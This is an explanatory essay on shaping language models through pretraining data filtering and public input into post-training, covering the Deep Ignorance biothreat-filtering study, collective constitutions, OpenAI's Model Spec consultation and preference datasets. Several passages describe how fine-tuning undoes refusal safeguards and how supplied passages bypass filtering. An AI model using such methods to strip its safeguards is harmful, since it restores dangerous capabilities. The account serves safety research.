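Post-training is much less secure when the goal is to keep a model from sharing dangerous knowledge. A model trained to refuse usually keeps the knowledge, as it does after most unlearning, and anyone who can download the model can often undo the refusal with a little fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that earlier safeguards of this kind failed within several hundred training steps.

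They tried leaving the knowledge out of pretraining instead. Their test case was harmless biology related to biological weapons. An automatic search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. In a milder version, a small model checked the flagged midtraining documents and restored those that looked harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage to about 5%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

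The resulting models, again with 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on the relevant biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of science they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by post-training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly broke the post-training safeguards, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

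Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data takes more work than getting answers from a model trained to refuse. The attacker has to find suitable texts and teach the model the subject almost from the beginning, instead of only changing how it responds, but this isn't impossible. Each of the team's attacks ran for about 17 hours on two processors, and someone with more data and time could go further.

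Fan and colleagues removed a similar share of their corpus with little effect, but they chose what to remove by website, so copies of the facts remained elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on a subject wherever it appeared, which left few copies for a model to learn from. No single publisher could do this, because only the developer can search everyone's pages.

Filtering is better at limiting what a model knows than at shaping how it behaves, because a model with no information about a virus can't supply any, but a model that has read nothing about how AIs behave must still do something when a user asks it to act. That helps explain why Tice's filter achieved less than a much smaller quantity of good examples. Adding false information worked badly in the biology experiment. Models trained on deliberately incorrect biology often scored higher, perhaps because the invented text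 made them familiar with the test's vocabulary.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore find much of what the filter had removed. Combining filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped the models from using supplied passages in this way. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

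The weakness matters less than it appears, since a person who has already found the right passage can read it without the model's help. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even use the weakness, by training the model without the dangerous papers and giving it the papers only when a vetted researcher asks.

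## Public input into how models behave after pretraining

A few hundred post-training examples can override what a model learned from millions of tokens of documents, so the people who choose those examples have a lot of power. Most of them are employees and contractors, but since 2023 a few developers have also asked members of the public how a model should behave. A participant can have far more influence per word than an author whose web pages end up in the pretraining data. However, participants need an invitation, which people don't need to publish a web page, and the developer can disregard the result.

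### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model writes two answers to the same request, and an AI judge uses a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", to pick the better one. Many such choices become the data for preference training.

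Anthropic's staff compiled the original list from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers made a second list from public votes. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not do so for race. The researchers left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

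Participants voted in Polis, an online tool for collecting the views of large groups. They could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements.

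To choose among these, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the voters into two groups, *A* and *B*, according to how they had voted. A statement's score was

share of *A* that agrees × share of *B* that agrees.

If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed with a statement, its score would be 0.57. If 86% of both agreed, it would be 0.74. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Since neither group's share can exceed 100%, every chosen statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group.

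About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and easily understood answers, and called for answers that are "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Its principles more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the ratings from paid workers used to train both models to be helpful. The public's principles therefore shaped only part of the post-training.

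| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher for every political group |

The lower bias is the most encouraging result. The test uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer to see whether the model falls back on stereotypes. Bias decreased most on questions about disability, as one would expect from the public's principles. But the team trained only one model on each list, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

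Although a representative sample of Americans produced the model, it resembled Americans less politically than the other model did, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because participants wanted impartiality, so the model declined more often to give an opinion. It didn't move left or right, but it was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

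The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models follow their constitutions closely. It compared two constitutions, and survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the one based on people's stated reasons and values, but models trained on the two had similar benchmark scores.

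Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's, but it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment when it trained Claude 3, released in March 2024. The January 2026 version, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges feedback from outside reviewers.

### Which proposals changed OpenAI's rules

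OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared those rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

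Without reading the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

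The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random rankings would agree with participants half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model applying the rules had learned from data on human preferences, so some of its agreement with participants may come from that training rather than from the written rules.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports what happened to the main proposals, and the wording of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) from that October is consistent with its account:

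| Subject | OpenAI's decision | Rule in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Clarified the rule | Allowed, whatever the topic, candidate or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected, despite substantial support | Not allowed if designed to manipulate their views |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | Not allowed, apart from exceptions such as artistic or scientific contexts |

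The clarification spelled out what OpenAI would already accept. The other two proposals would have relaxed rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, and the company had said it was less likely to change rules with more authority.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for its caution, since a person who likes one tailored political letter may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. However, OpenAI designed the exercise so that people ranked answers to individual prompts without having to consider wider social effects, then cited this as a reason for caution about larger changes. A fairer process would have told participants about the wider risk and asked them again. OpenAI also didn't check its final proposals with the people whose rankings had inspired them.

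OpenAI does not appear to have measured how the new wording changed any model. Its models don't yet follow the Model Spec fully, so changing the rules doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the rules as possible. Outsiders could use tests like these to check whether a rule the public asked for has had any effect.

No developer or government appears to have published a 2026 public input exercise with a measured effect on a model. Campaigners are instead asking for the public to have broader powers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to be central to international AI governance. Both proposals concern the governance of AI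 as a whole, which could affect people far more than the wording of a chatbot's rules.

### Preferences from many countries

Developers also collect public views as ratings, by showing people several answers and asking which is best. The raters have often been a small group. For a widely used Anthropic dataset called HH, 115 people made 169,352 comparisons, or nearly 1,500 each. Two later projects recruited more widely:

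| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations between its participants and language models, many on subjects about which cultures disagree. Participants came from 75 countries, and the British and American samples matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, including a short description of how they want AI to behave, so developers can see who disagreed with whom.

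Meta's researchers built Community Alignment after finding that a varied group of raters isn't enough. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests that reflected different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The team also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and suited only 41% of the people surveyed.

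Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, which limits what they can teach a model. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a developer generates four answers and all are secular, a religious rater can only choose the least bad one, and the data won't show what that rater wanted.

Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model to write four together that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values from 15% to 60%. They then trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to favour particular values. When they used the answers that PRISM's participants had seen, fine-tuning had almost no effect, and a judge preferred the new model to the original about half the time. When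 they used the more varied answers, the judge preferred the new model 70% to 90% of the time.

That experiment used GPT-4o both to choose the preferred answers and to judge the results, so it shows what a model can learn from consistent choices, not from thousands of people who disagree. It is still good evidence that whoever writes the options can restrict a public consultation as much as whoever selects the participants. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by generating three of its four answers to cover different opinions.

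### Why one judgement counts for more

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so one person can supply a much larger share of it. Tice and colleagues, for example, trained their models on 550 billion tokens before post-training, then on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

The historian with a million words online, or 1.33 million tokens, could have contributed to such a model in three ways:

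| Contribution | Calculation | Her share of that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Essays in the pretraining data | 550 billion ÷ 1.33 million | 1 in about 410,000 |
| The same amount of text as example answers | 4 billion ÷ 1.33 million | 1 in about 3,000 |
| 67 choices between answers | 250,000 ÷ 67 | 1 in about 3,700 |

The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Her share of preference training from that many comparisons would be about 110 times as large as her share of pretraining from everything she writes in her lifetime.

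A dataset's share of the training data doesn't measure its influence, because developers adjust a model more strongly in some stages than in others. But there are other reasons to expect a large effect from post-training, which comes last and uses the same format as real conversations. Its examples also address the model's behaviour directly, while a pretraining document such as an essay about a canal affects it only incidentally.

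A written principle can have even more influence. If an AI judge makes 100,000 comparisons and uses each of 100 principles equally often, each principle determines the result of 1,000 comparisons. Written principles matter more as developers replace human raters with AI judges. To build the preference data for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss model trained on permitted data, EPFL and its partners had an AI model score answers against written criteria. They also published a charter of principles and gave the smaller model an extra stage of training on it. Members of the public might therefore have more influence by helping to write such documents than by rating answers.

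### Four objections

The most serious objection is that the company chooses what to ask the public and may ignore the answer. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) says that people "are not empowered to influence the final configuration of language models". According to Lawfare, a handful of employees make the decisions through opaque internal processes. LawAI finds that lab employees write most of these documents, with some outside consultation.

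Developers can reply that they are responsible for harm their models cause and can't pass that responsibility on to survey respondents. They can also make it easier to see when they have overruled the public. OpenAI published its participants' responses and explained the main cases where it declined to follow them. This is better than secrecy because critics can dispute specific decisions, but it doesn't give the public control. A company that wanted to share control could commit in advance to adopt any proposal that passes an agreed threshold, except on a short list of safety matters. Huang and colleagues used such a threshold to write their constitution, but Anthropic had not committed to using the result in a product.

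Another objection is that paid raters, who accept tasks on labelling websites, haven't been elected and don't speak for anyone else. Volunteers are no more representative. Chatbot Arena, a website described in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), lets anyone compare two anonymous models, so its raters are whoever chooses to visit. Payment at least brings in people who couldn't afford to take part for free, and Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour. Its designers also made a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Careful sampling can show what a population would probably choose, but it doesn't give the raters authority to decide for that population, and the samples usually leave out people who have never used AI.

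Averaging can also hide the preferences of minorities. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a secular answer to the message about loss and 40% prefer a religious one. The usual method gives the secular answer a higher score, and training pushes the model towards that answer for everyone. The 40% may have no influence on what the model writes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the public constitution, calling it a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because group-aware consensus gave the smaller of the two groups an effective veto. But that protection extends only to groups that the software detects. Take 50 people who all oppose a statement and whom Polis has placed in a group of 668. If everyone else agrees, the score is

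(618 ÷ 668) × 1 ≈ 0.93,

and the statement passes easily. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping each person's ratings separate, as PRISM and Community Alignment do, and by offering several default styles of answer. That works well for tone or religion. It doesn't help with a rule such as whether a model may write targeted propaganda, where one choice has to apply to everyone.

Finally, post-training supplies little knowledge that the corpus lacks. Moderators of the 2023 vote removed a request for the AI to keep up with current events, because a principle can't supply a model with news. Likewise, a thousand people could vote for better Māori, but their vote wouldn't give the model any Māori text to learn from. Nor would a rule about accuracy teach it when the historian's canal opened.

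The objection is much weaker when the model already has the knowledge and seldom uses it. Llama rarely gave religious and traditional answers by default, but Zhang's team got them from the same model just by asking for variety. Public input can therefore change which known viewpoints a model expresses, but a community with little text in the corpus still needs to supply recordings or documents.

### Changing a model without asking

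People who don't want to persuade a company can download an open-weight model, whose internal numbers the developer has released, and fine-tune it themselves. Te Hiku did this to improve Whisper with its own recordings, and so did the company that adapted Apertus for translation in Ticino.

Apertus 1.5 makes this unusually practical because its developers released a version of the model from the end of each main stage of training, along with the example conversations and preference data. A church, a school or a political party could start from the version before preference training, replace the developers' judgements with its own, and keep everything else.

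It needn't retrain the whole model either. A popular method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small addition to them. In a typical case, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers gets an addition made by multiplying two thin grids, each with 4,096 × 16 numbers. That means training

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than 1% as many. For a small model, one good graphics card can be enough.

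Fine-tuning gives a group more control than any consultation has so far, since nobody can overrule its choices. It also lets groups that disagree keep different models, so a minority doesn't have to accept a model that averages everyone's preferences. But the group needs technical skill and good examples, and it has to test the result itself, because training on a small set of bad advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning also lets people remove a model's safeguards.

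The changes also affect only the people who use that copy. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users override many of the model's defaults, for example by setting its tone or asking it to argue from a particular point of view. But users can't change the defaults for everyone else, and most people probably don't change their own, just as they don't change the settings that decide whether their websites and chats become training data.
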